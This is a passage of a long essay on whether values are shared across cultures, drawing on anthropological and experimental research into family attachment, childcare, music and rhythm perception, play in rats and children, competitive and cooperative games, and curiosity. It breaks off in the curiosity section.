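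Among the Mosuo of southwest China, lovers traditionally live apart. In what outsiders call a walking marriage, a man visits his lover at night and returns in the morning to his mother's house, where he helps bring up his sisters' children. His own children live with their mother's family. The title of the anthropologist Cai Hua's book about the Mosuo, *A Society Without Fathers or Husbands*, exaggerates. Some Mosuo do marry, many visiting relationships last for years, and the anthropologist Siobhán Mattison and her colleagues found that fathers often help their children and that the children benefit. The Mosuo are better evidence against a universal form of marriage than against lasting attachment.

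### Who looks after children

Affection for children seems to vary less than affection between lovers. In WGBH's *Not everybody likes kissing* (2015), Jankowiak says adults everywhere seem to kiss babies or small children. The two kinds of affection may also share an origin. Bode and colleagues suggest that romantic love took over parts of the older bond between mother and infant, including attachment and obsessive thinking, and combined them with sexual desire. They date this change to between eight million and 300,000 years ago, a range so wide that the proposal remains speculative.

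People differ a good deal in who provides the care. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that human mothers have always depended on "alloparents", helpers other than the parents, such as grandmothers, aunts and older children. She thinks human children mature too slowly and need too much food for a mother to raise them alone. A wild chimpanzee mother carries her newborn and rarely lets others take it. Among the Efe, foragers in the Congo basin, women pass babies around from birth, and by about four months an infant spends more than half the day with people other than its mother.

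Records of child deaths support part of Hrdy's argument. In 2008, Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed studies of 45 populations, mostly without modern medicine. Young children were much more likely to die if their mother died, but only about a third of the studies found that a father's presence improved survival. Maternal grandmothers usually helped. Help from kin may therefore be universal, even though different relatives provide it in different places. Other anthropologists think Hrdy understates the role of mothers. Melvin Konner, who studied !Kung infants, argued that mothers remain the main carers in every known foraging society, including the Efe.

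### Infanticide and neglect

In many societies, some parents have killed or abandoned newborns. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found reports of infanticide in most of the 60 societies they examined for *Homicide* (1988). The usual reasons were that the baby was deformed or very ill, that the husband was not the father, or that the mother could not cope, for example because she had twins, was still nursing an older child or had no man to support her. Hrdy reads such cases as evidence that a mother's commitment depends on her circumstances and the help she can expect. A mother who gives up a newborn to save a two-year-old may value both children but be unable to keep both alive.

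In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), Nancy Scheper-Hughes concluded that mother love as the Western middle class understands it is not natural, and that it depends on being able to expect one's children to survive. She had done years of fieldwork in a shantytown in northeast Brazil where hunger and infant death were routine. She described mothers who kept an emotional distance from babies they judged too weak to live, gave them less food and medical care, and showed little grief when they died.

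Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun had already disputed her account in 1988, in reply to her earlier articles. In their fieldwork in the region, they met mothers who went to great lengths to save sick babies, taking them to healers and then to clinics that made them wait or turned them away. Apparent neglect was often a lack of access to care. Mothers also had a religious reason not to cry. They believed that a dead infant became an angel and that tears would wet its wings and keep it from reaching heaven.

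This criticism is strongest about grief, because an observer cannot infer indifference from a custom that forbids crying. The criticism doesn't rule out that some mothers withheld care. But Scheper-Hughes described mothers who became deeply attached to the children who survived, so even on her account mothers were disposed to love a child. Poverty affected when they allowed themselves to feel that love and which children received it.

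### The dispute over good care

In attachment theory, the British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants have evolved to form strong bonds with one or a few carers, whom they use as a safe base. His colleague Mary Ainsworth, who observed families in Uganda and then in Baltimore, linked secure bonds to sensitive care, which means noticing a baby's signals and responding promptly and suitably. She also devised the Strange Situation, a test in which a mother leaves her one-year-old in an unfamiliar room for a few minutes and then returns. A secure child seeks comfort from her and soon settles, an avoidant child ignores her, and a resistant child clings but stays angry or upset.

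In 1988 Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg combined the results of nearly 2,000 such tests from eight countries. Secure children were the largest group in every country, and the differences between samples from the same country were about one and a half times as large as those between countries. However, most of the countries were Western, and the test may not measure the same thing everywhere. Japanese babies of the time were hardly ever apart from their mothers, so a separation that mildly worried an American child could terrify a Japanese child and make them look resistant. Measurement invariance can therefore fail in experiments as well as in questionnaires.

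Critics also argue that attachment theory mistakes one culture's ideal of motherhood for a human need. Robert LeVine and his colleagues found that Gusii mothers in Kenya held their babies close and soothed them quickly, but seldom talked to them or looked into their eyes. The mothers wanted first to keep their babies alive and later to raise obedient children. The psychologist Heidi Keller reports that Nso farmers in Cameroon value a calm baby who is at ease with many carers, and direct a baby's movements instead of following its lead. Nso mothers consider this good training, though a follower of Ainsworth might find it intrusive.

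Defenders such as van IJzendoorn and Judi Mesman reply that sensitivity doesn't require talk or eye contact. A mother who feels her baby stir on her back and moves it to her breast has noticed a signal and responded to it. This reply makes the theory more plausible as a universal, but also closer to the broad headings that Geertz mocked. If any locally approved response counts as sensitive, the theory no longer explains much about what good care is. For the theory to keep its content, researchers would need to show that children whose signals go unanswered do worse even by the standards of their own community. They have much more evidence of this kind from Western families than from villages where a dozen people look after each child.

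## Music in field reports and recordings

Researchers can test how widely people share music by recording one people's songs and playing them to another, which they can't do with love. Writers have long disagreed about how universal music is. The poet Henry Wadsworth Longfellow called it "the universal language of mankind" in 1835. In 1971 the ethnomusicologist George List answered that its only universal aspect seemed to be that most people make it.

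### A search of 315 societies

Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and diversity in human song*, searched the eHRAF archive and found descriptions of music in 309 of its 315 societies. According to sources outside the archive, the other six, including the Turkmen and the Hazara, also had music, so on this evidence music is an absolute universal.

The team then studied 60 of these societies more closely. Each came from a different cultural cluster, and the people who drew up the sample had chosen societies with mostly independent histories, which reduces Galton's problem. All 60 had songs with words.

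Many ethnomusicologists object that this kind of count depends on a Western category. Leongómez, Havlíček and Roberts (2022) give two examples in *Musicality in human vocal communication*. The Igbo word *nkwa* covers dancing as well as singing and playing instruments, and Australian Aboriginal songs combine visual, performing and oral arts. Some scholars prefer to speak of "musics", each of which makes sense only within its own society. On this view, an anthropologist who reports that the Igbo have music is applying a foreign category to one part of a larger practice.

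Leongómez and colleagues accept that the variation is enormous, but they distinguish music, a behaviour, from musicality, the capacity to process musical information. They think everyone has this capacity, probably from soon after birth, whatever each society does with it. They also cite the ethnomusicologist John Blacking, who held that every society has something an outsider can recognise as music.

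The reply seems good enough for the test of presence, but it doesn't help much with rank. An Igbo villager who prizes *nkwa* may care most about the dancing or the company, and it isn't clear what it would mean for her to rank the musical part separately. Mehr and colleagues did not ask anyone to weigh music against other goods, so their count doesn't show how highly people rank it.

### Variation within and between societies

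For the 60 societies, Mehr and colleagues collected 4,709 descriptions of song and annotated each for 66 features, such as the singer's age, the size of the audience and the occasion. They then looked for a few underlying dimensions along which many of these features vary together. Three came out:

- *Formality* runs from children singing in small informal groups to adult ceremonies with instruments and large audiences.
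- *Arousal* runs from people singing quietly to themselves to lively events with many singers and dancers.
- *Religiosity* runs from community celebrations to funerals, shamanic ceremonies and spirit possession.

Each description received a score on each dimension, so the team could compare differences inside a society with differences between societies. The comparison is

ratio = *W* / *B*

with *W* and *B* standing, as in the ICC, for the variance within and between societies. The ratio was 5.58 for formality, 6.39 for arousal and 6.21 for religiosity. A ratio of about 6 corresponds to a between-society share of roughly 14%.

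A funeral song and a lullaby from the same village usually differ more in their circumstances than the average songs of two villages do. Still, on each dimension about a third of the societies differed significantly from the world average. The Kanuri of West Africa, for example, had the least formal singing in the sample, and the Akan had the most religious. But a song of average formality would not have been unusual in any of the 60 societies.

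The ratio covers only the three dimensions, which together capture 26.6% of the variability in the annotations (15.5%, 6.2% and 4.9%). Societies could differ much more in the rest, though some of it is noise. Differences in how much detail ethnographers give about similar events may also raise *W*, as careless answers do in a survey.

More importantly for the question of shared values, the scores describe the occasions on which people sing, but not the melodies or how much anyone enjoyed the singing. Two peoples could have the same mix of solemn and boisterous singing and still dislike each other's songs.

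The descriptions do show what people use song for. Mehr and colleagues tested 20 proposed links between song and other activities by checking whether each activity came up more often in passages about song than in other passages by the same ethnographers. Fourteen links passed on both measures, including those with dance, healing, mourning, work, play and infant care. Dance came up in 1,499 passages about song, against an expected 431. The link with infant care was much weaker, with 63 passages against an expected 44, perhaps because ethnographers seldom saw or wrote about mothers singing to babies. Love, war and group bonding passed on only one measure.

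### Telling a song's use from its sound

A second part of the project tested whether songs with the same purpose sound alike. Mehr and colleagues looked for one dance song, one lullaby, one healing song and one love song from each of 30 world regions. They found 118 of the 120, from 86 mostly small-scale societies. They chose the recordings from written notes, without listening to them, so that they couldn't favour songs that sounded the way they expected. Then 29,357 visitors to a website heard some of the songs and guessed which of the four types each was. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

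| Type of song | Usual setting in the ethnographies | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Dance | formal, lively, secular | 54.4% |
| Lullaby | informal, calm | 45.6% |
| Healing | formal, lively, religious | 43.3% |
| Love | informal, calm, secular | 26.2% |
| All four | | 42.4% |

Listeners who had never heard traditional music did almost as well as the rest. A computer model trained on musicians' ratings and transcriptions of songs from 29 regions did slightly better than people, correctly classifying 50.8% of songs from the thirtieth. Most of the cues were unsurprising. For example, dance songs are faster than lullabies and have stronger accents. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography*, a later collection of 1,007 excerpts in 413 languages, confirmed that a song's sound predicts its use and extended the finding to more kinds of song.

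These results suggest that people everywhere tend to match certain kinds of sound to certain purposes. But the tendency is weak, since listeners were wrong more often than right. Outsiders could barely identify love songs, even though love is close to universal. Most of the listeners also came from societies with heavy exposure to Western music, and Mehr and colleagues say the same test is still needed with people who lack that exposure.

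### Features common to nine regions

In 2015, Patrick Savage and his colleagues looked for common musical features in 304 recordings from the *Garland Encyclopedia of World Music*. They coded 32 features by ear and found none that occurred in every recording. But 18 were common in all nine of the regions they compared, which makes them statistical universals. Most of the songs in each region had words, for example, and used a steady beat, short phrases and scales of no more than seven notes. Ten features also tended to occur together, so music for groups was more likely to have drums, repetition and dancing. Savage and his colleagues suspect that this kind of music spread because it helps people act in unison.

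One of the 18 features was that the performers were men. The team attributed this mainly to restrictions on women, who play and sing as well as men when they are free of those restrictions. A musical feature can therefore be common worldwide even if some musicians would not have chosen it.

Mehr and colleagues criticised the sample because the encyclopedia's recordings were not systematically selected from the world's societies, and so could not support conclusions about all of humanity. Savage's team had a partial answer. The encyclopedia aimed to show the variety of the world's music, so it probably exaggerates the differences, and features that are common even in this sample are stronger evidence of what is widespread. The criticism that the features were ambiguous is harder to answer. When a second person coded 30 of the recordings, the two coders agreed 81% of the time, but they would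 have agreed on much of that by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45.

The correction for shared ancestry also has a weakness. Savage's team used language family trees to account for historical links between peoples, but *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* reports that musical similarity correlates only weakly with language and genes (0.10 to 0.18). Peoples who speak unrelated languages may well have borrowed each other's music, which a language tree would not show. Savage's team did set aside 103 recordings with known signs of borrowing, which should have removed the most obvious cases.

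### Hearing rhythm in 15 countries

The people who code recordings for analysis have usually trained in Western music and may hear Western patterns in what they code. Better sampling can't fix this problem. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) avoided it by testing listeners directly, in 39 groups from 15 countries.

Each participant heard three clicks repeating in a two-second loop, with random gaps between them, and tapped along. The computer then played their tapping back as the next rhythm to copy, and this continued for five rounds, as in the game of telephone. Nobody copies a rhythm perfectly, and people's errors lean towards rhythms that come naturally to them. After five rounds the tapping has drifted most of the way to those rhythms, so the researchers can see which ones they are.

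In all 39 groups, people's responses drifted towards rhythms whose gaps form ratios of small whole numbers. Every group favoured 1:1:1, which is an even beat, and 1:1:2, in which one gap is twice as long as the others. The task allowed people to settle on any rhythm or on none, so this result was not guaranteed.

Apart from those two rhythms, the groups' preferences differed, often in line with local music. The pattern 3:3:2 was strongest among dancers from the village of Sagele in Mali, and it appeared in 46% of the music the team recorded there. Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana favoured 2:2:3. Drummers in Mali even favoured the awkward 7:2:3, which they recognised as the rhythm of a popular dance called Maraka.

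Listening alone seems to be enough to produce such differences, since musicians and non-musicians did not differ significantly in the United States, Japan or South Korea. Jacoby and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Turkish and American adults differed in their sensitivity to the 2:2:3 rhythm, while infants in the two countries did not. People may therefore start out sensitive to a wide range of rhythms and lose sensitivity to those they never hear.

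University students and online participants, wherever they lived, resembled one another and Americans more than other groups did. This is further reason to suspect that the online surveys of love overstate agreement between countries.

### Liking consonant chords

The tapping experiment measures how people hear and reproduce rhythms, not what they enjoy. The best evidence on enjoyment comes from a dispute about chords. Most Western listeners find C and G pleasant together and C and F sharp grating. The first pair is consonant, with frequencies in the simple ratio 3:2, and the second is dissonant. According to *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (2016), scientists have commonly assumed that the preference for consonance is biological, while ethnomusicologists and composers have argued that Western musical culture created it.

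It is hard to test whether people prefer consonant chords because of exposure to Western music, since few people have never heard Western pop. Josh McDermott, Ricardo Godoy and their colleagues went to the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom live several days' travel from a town. MIT reports that more than 100 Tsimane' rated dissonant chords as likeable as consonant ones. In the same test, Spanish-speaking Bolivians in a nearby town and in La Paz slightly preferred consonance, Americans preferred it more, and American musicians preferred it most. The preference grew with exposure to Western music. The Tsimane' usually perform one at a time, so they have little experience of chords in their own music.

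Rating tasks can mislead in places where people rarely meet researchers. Bryant (2022), in *Vocal communication across cultures*, warns that the tasks may confuse participants, or that participants may take them for intelligence tests and look for a right answer. Confusion about the scale could explain why the Tsimane' rated all chords alike. But they could tell the two kinds of chord apart, and they rated laughter and gasps much as the other groups did, so confusion is unlikely.

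A later experiment more clearly separated how people hear notes from whether they like them. Two notes heard together can fuse, or sound like one. *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians* reports that Tsimane' and American listeners tended to hear the same pairs as fused but differed in which pairs they liked. The Americans preferred consonant pairs by 1.21 standard deviations with synthetic notes and 0.65 with sung ones, while the Tsimane' preferred them by 0.10 and 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

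Some researchers think biology may still play a part in the preference. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* points out that a taste can vary with exposure and still have a shared biological basis. A result from the Mafa of Cameroon also seems to conflict with the Tsimane' one. According to Leongómez and colleagues, the Mafa preferred original recordings, both Western and Mafa, to versions that researchers had altered to make them more dissonant.

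The two findings may be compatible, because dissonance has more than one component. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, a review, distinguishes the simple frequency ratios of a chord from interference, the roughness that results when close frequencies clash. The Tsimane' disliked roughness as much as other listeners did, and lacked only the preference for simple ratios. If the altered recordings were rougher, the Mafa could have disliked them for that roughness. The shared response would then be a dislike of roughness, and the pleasure a Western listener takes in a perfect fifth would be largely learned.

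### The Northern Aché

Mehr and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people in all societies dance, and they found lullabies in all 30 regions they studied. Kim Hill, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, then told Manvir Singh, one of the project's leaders, that he knew of an exception. Hill and Singh described the exception in a 2025 publication with colleagues.

The Northern Aché are an Indigenous people of Paraguay who number about 800, according to HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025). Hill spent more than 120 months living in their communities between 1977 and 2020. UC Davis, where Singh works, reports that in that time neither Hill nor other researchers saw anyone dance or heard anyone sing to a baby.

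The Aché do have music. Apart from church singing, which missionaries introduced, adults sing alone. Men sing mostly about hunting and sometimes about current events or quarrels, while women sing mostly about relatives who have died. Children occasionally imitate the adults' songs. The case does not change the count of 315 societies, but it means that dance and lullabies are at best nearly universal.

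It is hard to dismiss this as a gap in the record, because Hill ate with these families, learned their language and listened to their children cry for years. He also saw parents tickle their babies, pull funny faces and talk playfully to calm them. By contrast, *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* reports that women among the BaYaka, who are foragers in the Congo basin, were likelier to sing on foraging trips when they were carrying a baby, and that they may yodel loudly to console one that is crying hard.

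The Aché probably used to dance and sing lullabies too. Arizona State University's *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* includes a photograph of their southern relatives dancing together and playing flutes. The Northern Aché also lost shamanism, farming and the ability to make fire. Singh and Hill think most of these losses happened when the population shrank drastically. Dance and lullabies may instead have disappeared when the Aché moved onto reservations, as their puberty ceremonies and hunting magic did. According to Nautilus, they were forced to move after deforestation, at a time when colonists and disease had killed much of the population.

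A shrinking population can lose a practice without anyone deciding to give it up. If only a few dozen adults are left and the best singers among them die, children have nobody to copy. They can still learn to dance or to sing a baby to sleep, but one of them would have to reinvent the practice and others take it up. Parents who already have ways to quiet a child have little reason to look for another. The Aché evidently did not reinvent lullabies in 43 years, although Singh thinks they would have found them useful.

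This is why Singh compares dance and lullabies to making fire rather than to smiling, which develops without teaching. He adds that people may still have evolved dispositions to dance and to respond to lullabies, and that the case shows only that these dispositions depend more on cultural transmission than he and others had supposed. The capacity for both may still be a psychological universal, but the evidence from the Aché alone can't confirm this. A direct test would be to see whether lullabies soothe Aché infants as they soothe others.

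The Aché comforted their children, as people elsewhere do with lullabies, and the women expressed their grief in song. Hill's impression was that the Aché cared most about family and friends, and that people everywhere are interested in basically the same things. This is one fieldworker's judgement, though few people have had a better chance to form one. The rest of his account may soon be difficult to check. Missionaries have become more active among the Aché since his fieldwork ended in 2020, and Singh and Hill note that the missionaries may have introduced dance and lullabies. An ethnographer who heard an Aché mother singing to her baby now might reasonably count the Aché among the societies that have lullabies.

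## Play and games among children, adults and other animals

The Aché parents who sang no lullabies still tickled their babies and pulled funny faces at them. Play seems to depend less on cultural transmission than lullabies do, and much of the evidence comes from animals with little or no culture.

### What counts as play

People are readier to see play in animals that resemble them, as Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, point out. Some researchers used to call the wrestling of young rats immature aggression, though hardly anyone would have said the same of puppies. The ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five criteria that apply to any species. As *Nature play in early childhood education* summarises them, play

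- is not fully functional, so it may look useful but does not help the animal survive
- is voluntary and pleasurable, and the animal does it for its own sake
- differs from serious behaviour in form or timing, for example by being incomplete or clumsy
- recurs, but not in a rigid way
- begins when the animal is well fed, warm and safe.

Wrestling among young rats fits the definition of play. *Crying With Laughter*, a paper on tickling rats, describes one rat holding another on its back for two or three seconds, which researchers call pinning. The rats do this repeatedly and sometimes swap roles. Neither gains food or territory, and anxiety suppresses the behaviour.

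*Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* (2019) describes a girl of seven and a half who used a can as a baby doll while her younger sister watched. The can needed no care, so she was only playing at childcare. If she had carried her sister around instead, the case would be harder to classify. Weisfeld and Cronin Weisfeld (2016), in *Is Play an Emotion?*, note that girls often play with younger siblings while caring for them, and that children in traditional cultures typically regard such work as play. Burghardt's criteria exclude it if they exclude everything useful, but the child may be enjoying it for its own sake, so researchers who measure hours of play have to decide whether to count it.

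### Play fighting in rats

Young rats seem to need little practice with other rats to be able to play. Ikemoto and Panksepp (1992), in *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, separated some pups from their families at 15 days old and left others with their mother and littermates, or with littermates only. From 24 days they housed all the pups singly, then tested them in pairs. The pups isolated early wrestled as often as the others. In a maze with company down one arm and food down the other, they chose company more often than family-reared pups did. They had spent their first two weeks with their families, so they had some experience but little chance to practise.

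Rats can also play without a cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain that supports much of learning and planning. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) removed the cortex from newborn pups. Pairs of these rats later pinned each other about half as often as pairs of intact rats did, but they invited play just as often and moved just as vigorously. When the team paired them with intact rats, the difference in pinning disappeared. The team thought clumsier movement and a duller sense of touch could explain the drop.

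The cortex still affects how well a rat plays. Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010), in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, conclude that deeper brain regions supply the motivation and the basic behaviour, while the cortex adjusts play to the animal's age and situation. According to National Geographic, a rat without a cortex does not learn to play more gently with a more dominant male.

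Later researchers have begun to trace the deeper circuit. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns*, studied the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. When they silenced it with a drug in four rats, the rats chased the experimenter's hand less and gave fewer ultrasonic calls when tickled. Of 82 cells the team analysed during such chases, 41 became more active and 10 became less active. A second drug also disturbed the rats' movements, which could by itself make them play less. But switching off only the region's side columns, where the most play-responsive cells lay, disrupted play as well. Gloveli told Scientific American that the periaqueductal gray is one part of a larger circuit. *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior* (2026) adds a pathway involved in reward, which inhibits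 the ventral pallidum. Young rats of both sexes play normally only when this pathway quietens and the ventral pallidum becomes active.

Conditioning experiments offer some evidence about whether animals value play. The review *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* (2024) cites experiments, mainly on rats, in which the chance to play worked as a reward. For most other species the evidence is only indirect, such as animals returning to play again.

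Play occurs in most vertebrates and some invertebrates, according to *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans. Biologists still debate whether the different types of play evolved separately, so these animals may not all have inherited it from one ancestor. Some mammals hardly play. Sergio Pellis suspects that most mammals have the drive to play but that short, precarious lives keep some species, such as mice, from expressing it. The drive would then resemble a psychological universal that exists without the corresponding behaviour, though a drive that an animal never shows is hard to verify.

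Rat pups kept alone still know how to wrestle, which culture can't explain. Children wrestle too, so human rough-and-tumble play plausibly rests on a drive much older than culture. The rat experiments offer less support for an inherited drive behind pretend play or chess.

### How much children play

Lew-Levy, Reckin and colleagues (2022), in *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation*, pooled 85,597 observations of 690 children and adolescents in 12 societies that do at least some foraging. The Hadza of Tanzania got 5% of their food from sources other than foraging, and the Matsigenka of Peru got 97%. Children aged about three to six were playing in 9% to 58% of observations, depending on the society. The gap may partly reflect differences in how fieldworkers collected the data, and three of the samples had no more than 15 children. Even so, small children played in every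 society studied.

Between middle childhood and adolescence, children played less and worked more, with food production rising from 11% to 21% of observations and household work from 12% to 19%. Girls often have to start working earlier. BaYaka boys played for about a third of their hours in camp between the ages of 5 and 12, whereas girls' play declined after age five as they took on childcare and chores. Tsimane children in Bolivia spent about a quarter of their time playing, according to *Object play in Tsimane children* (2025), and boys again played more than girls.

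Farming probably leaves children less time for play than foraging does. Ember and Cunnar, cited by Lew-Levy and colleagues, surveyed ethnographies and found that children aged six to ten worked less on average among foragers than among farmers and herders, although forager children's work ranged from rare to substantial.

Children's play tends to reflect local adult life. Older Tsimane girls played more with pans, bowls and knives, and boys with slingshots, bows and guns. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review, lists many foraging peoples whose children build little huts and hearths and pretend to dig yams or hunt nearby. It also reports that Efe children imitate adult work in their play far more than American children do.

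### Whether adults join in

Western parents often think playing with their children is part of raising them well. The anthropologist David Lancy has argued that this is unusual, and that in most societies adults leave play to children. He described the children of Kpelle farmers in Liberia playing on open ground near working adults, who could watch them without joining in. In 2007 Lancy, Suzanne Gaskins and Wendy Haight distinguished three kinds of community: those that cultivate children's play, such as middle-class American families, those that merely accept it, such as the Kpelle, and those that restrict it in favour of work, such as Maya villagers in Yucatán.

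The few BaYaka observations are consistent with Lancy's claim, since adults were present in only two of nine recorded play events. Aché parents did play with babies, which doesn't fit a strong version of that claim. Parents can also value play without joining in. The review of forager childhoods cites an ethnographer's report that Aka parents in central Africa believe children who do not play will fail to learn. These parents presumably value play partly for what it teaches.

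### Games with winners and losers

Other animals play, but as far as anyone knows only humans play games with rules. Roberts, Arth and Bush (1959), in *Games in Culture*, defined a game as organised play with competition, two or more sides, agreed rules and a way of deciding who has won. They called everything else, such as spinning tops or making string figures, an amusement. They divided games into those of physical skill, chance and strategy.

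Deaner and Smith (2012), in *Sex Differences in Sports Across 50 Societies*, used nearly the same categories to search the ethnographies of 60 societies, each from a different world region. They called games of physical skill sports and limited amusements to children's physical ones.

| Activity | Societies with a record | Number recorded | Males took part in | Females took part in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
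| Sports | 50 | 248 | 95% | 20% |
| Games of strategy | 19 | 30 | 100% | 20% |
| Games of chance | 17 | 30 | 87% | 73% |
| Children's amusements | 47 | 195 | 69% | 72% |

The ten societies without a recorded sport may well have had some. Ethnographers who described few amusements also tended to describe few sports (a correlation of 0.60), which suggests that some of them weren't interested in recreation. They may also have overlooked women's games, but they didn't ignore all female play, since they recorded slightly more amusements for girls than for boys. Women had a larger share of the sports in societies where descent and residence did not both follow the male line. The record of who plays partly reflects who was allowed to play, as with the women who sang less in public in some societies.

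A few peoples seem to have no competitive games. D-PLACE's *Games [EA035]*, from an online database of cultures, lists 26 of 486 societies as having no game with a winner and a loser. The Batek, foragers in Malaysia, are a well-described case. According to the website Peaceful Societies (2014), Batek children would swim, jump off a log and then take turns being a tiger that chases people, and nobody won or lost. Their ethnographers connected this with the lack of competition among adults. Whether the Batek have games at all depends on the definition. If a game needs a winner, games are at most near-universal. Dropping that requirement makes it safer to call games universal, but the term then covers activities with little in common.

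### Strategy games and social complexity

Roberts and his colleagues thought that games model life in the societies that play them. They found games of strategy mainly in societies with social classes and central political authority, and predicted that simple societies would lack such games and resist borrowing them.

de Voogt (2017), in *Strategic interactions*, describes a people who don't behave as predicted. The Ju|'hoan of Botswana and Namibia, whom older ethnographies call the !Kung, are traditionally egalitarian foragers. They have adopted card games and a board game from their neighbours, and they also play n!àì, which de Voogt thinks they developed themselves or shared with related peoples. Two players face each other and each throws out one arm on the beat of a song. If both choose right or both choose left, the side called lightning wins. If they choose opposite arms, the side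 called steenbok wins. The ideal strategy is to choose at random, but people are bad at being random, so a good player can read an opponent. In one long game, a player won about 70% of the bouts against a particular rival. Winners sometimes waved their behinds in the losers' faces, to general laughter.

The case refutes the prediction as an absolute rule. De Voogt also says that complexity no longer explains where strategy games occur, but a statistical association can hold despite exceptions, and Garry Chick's 1998 replication found the association again. The association also needs a correction for Galton's problem, because neighbouring societies readily copy each other's games.

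### Cooperation in Austronesian games

Because Roberts and his colleagues had defined games as competitive, researchers neglected non-competitive games for decades. In *Games and enculturation*, Leisterer-Peoples, Ross and colleagues (2021) studied historical descriptions of 168 games from 25 peoples who speak Austronesian languages, most of them in the Pacific. They classed 85 as competitive, 23 as solitary and 60 as cooperative. But in 45 of the cooperative games, one team played against another, and only seven were cooperative throughout.

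Researchers expected games to train children for adult life. After they corrected for shared ancestry, the odds that a game was cooperative rather than competitive were about twice as high among peoples who often fought outsiders, and less than half as high among peoples with frequent violence inside their own communities. Games were also more often cooperative among peoples who hunted in groups on land, but not among those who fished in groups. Social stratification made no clear difference, although earlier comparisons of a few societies had suggested that egalitarian peoples play more cooperatively.

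The evidence is fragile. Eleven of the 25 peoples contributed only one to three games, and when Leisterer-Peoples and colleagues put hunting and conflict into the same model, neither effect was reliable. They tallied kinds of game, so a game that children played daily counted the same as one they played once a year.

Experiments also give mixed support to the idea that games train character. Leisterer-Peoples and colleagues cite a German experiment in which cooperative games made children more willing to share. But *Competition in Early Childhood* (2026), a review, includes a six-week Swedish study of 65 children and a German study of 144. In both, the type of game made no difference to how children later treated others, though the Swedish children enjoyed the cooperative games more. Six weeks of board games is a weak test of how playing games throughout childhood might affect character.

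### From playing to valuing play

Small children everywhere play, apparently because they enjoy it, so play is more clearly universal than almost any other good. The amount of time children spend playing is much weaker evidence of how highly they value it compared with other goods. Ikemoto and Panksepp's rats could choose between company and food, but a BaYaka girl who stops playing at six may do so because she has a baby to carry, not because she values play less.

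Adults have both honoured and condemned play. Athens gave Olympic victors free meals for life. In 1643 the English Parliament ordered the burning of the *Book of Sports*, in which James I had permitted archery and dancing on Sundays after church. The Qur'an condemns gambling together with wine, whereas in the *Mahabharata* a king feels bound to accept a challenge at dice and loses his kingdom. A ban is good evidence that many people want to do something, but not that those who ban it see any good in it. Often people disagree about how important play is compared with other things they value, such as worship. Many of the Puritans who hated the *Book of Sports* objected mainly to games being played on Sundays, and less to the games themselves.

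Adults may also value a game more for the company than for the play. De Voogt thinks adults use games to engage other people, and that games compete with music, food and drink for this purpose. Having these other options may help explain why not every Ju|'hoan adult plays.

Games seem to cross cultural borders more easily than songs do. De Voogt notes that card games introduced by European colonisers kept almost the same rules throughout the world, and that players need little knowledge of each other's culture to enjoy a board game together. The game N!àì is an exception because it depends on music. Outsiders can grasp the rules but struggle to hear the beat on which a player scores.

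## Curiosity and the worth given to inquiry

The review *To know or not to know?* points out that psychologists have no agreed definition of curiosity. A child who takes a toy apart may be playing or investigating, and an observer often can't tell which. The word can refer to a drive to explore, the habit of asking questions, or the esteem a culture gives to inquiry. A people can have one of these without the others. Children might explore everything within reach in a village where adults think questions are rude, and a state might honour its scholars but punish anyone who studies a forbidden subject.

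### The drive to explore

Many primates look for information they can use. According to *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, lemurs, macaques, capuchins and all the great apes try to find out where food is hidden. They may only want the food, so a test of curiosity for its own sake has to remove the reward.

Around 1950, the American psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles, such as a hasp held shut by a pin and a hook. The monkeys gained nothing by opening the puzzles, but they kept working at them and got better. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, a review, credits Harlow with coining the term "intrinsic motivation" for this behaviour. When he introduced rewards, the monkeys explored the puzzles less of their own accord than unrewarded monkeys did. The results were hard to explain for psychologists who thought that all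 motivated behaviour served to reduce bodily needs such as hunger.

Harlow's monkeys may have enjoyed handling the parts more than finding out how they worked. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating an interest in information. Japanese macaques played a touchscreen game, without rewards, in which two buttons made a puppet appear in more or less predictable places. When the difference in predictability was large enough to perceive, the macaques' choices shifted towards the moderately uncertain button.

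Human infants show a similar preference in what they look at. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a box that opened again and again, sometimes with a toy inside and sometimes empty. They measured how surprising each opening was as

surprise = −log₂(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that an ideal observer would have given the event after seeing the earlier ones. Suppose the toy has appeared four times out of four. The observer in their model would then put the chance of seeing it again at 5/6, so another appearance carries only 0.26 bits of surprise, while an empty box carries 2.58. The infants were least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to an event with a probability of about 42%. They tended to lose interest when events were much more or much less predictable than that. The effect was small,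 but it was larger in a second experiment with three boxes and 30 other infants.

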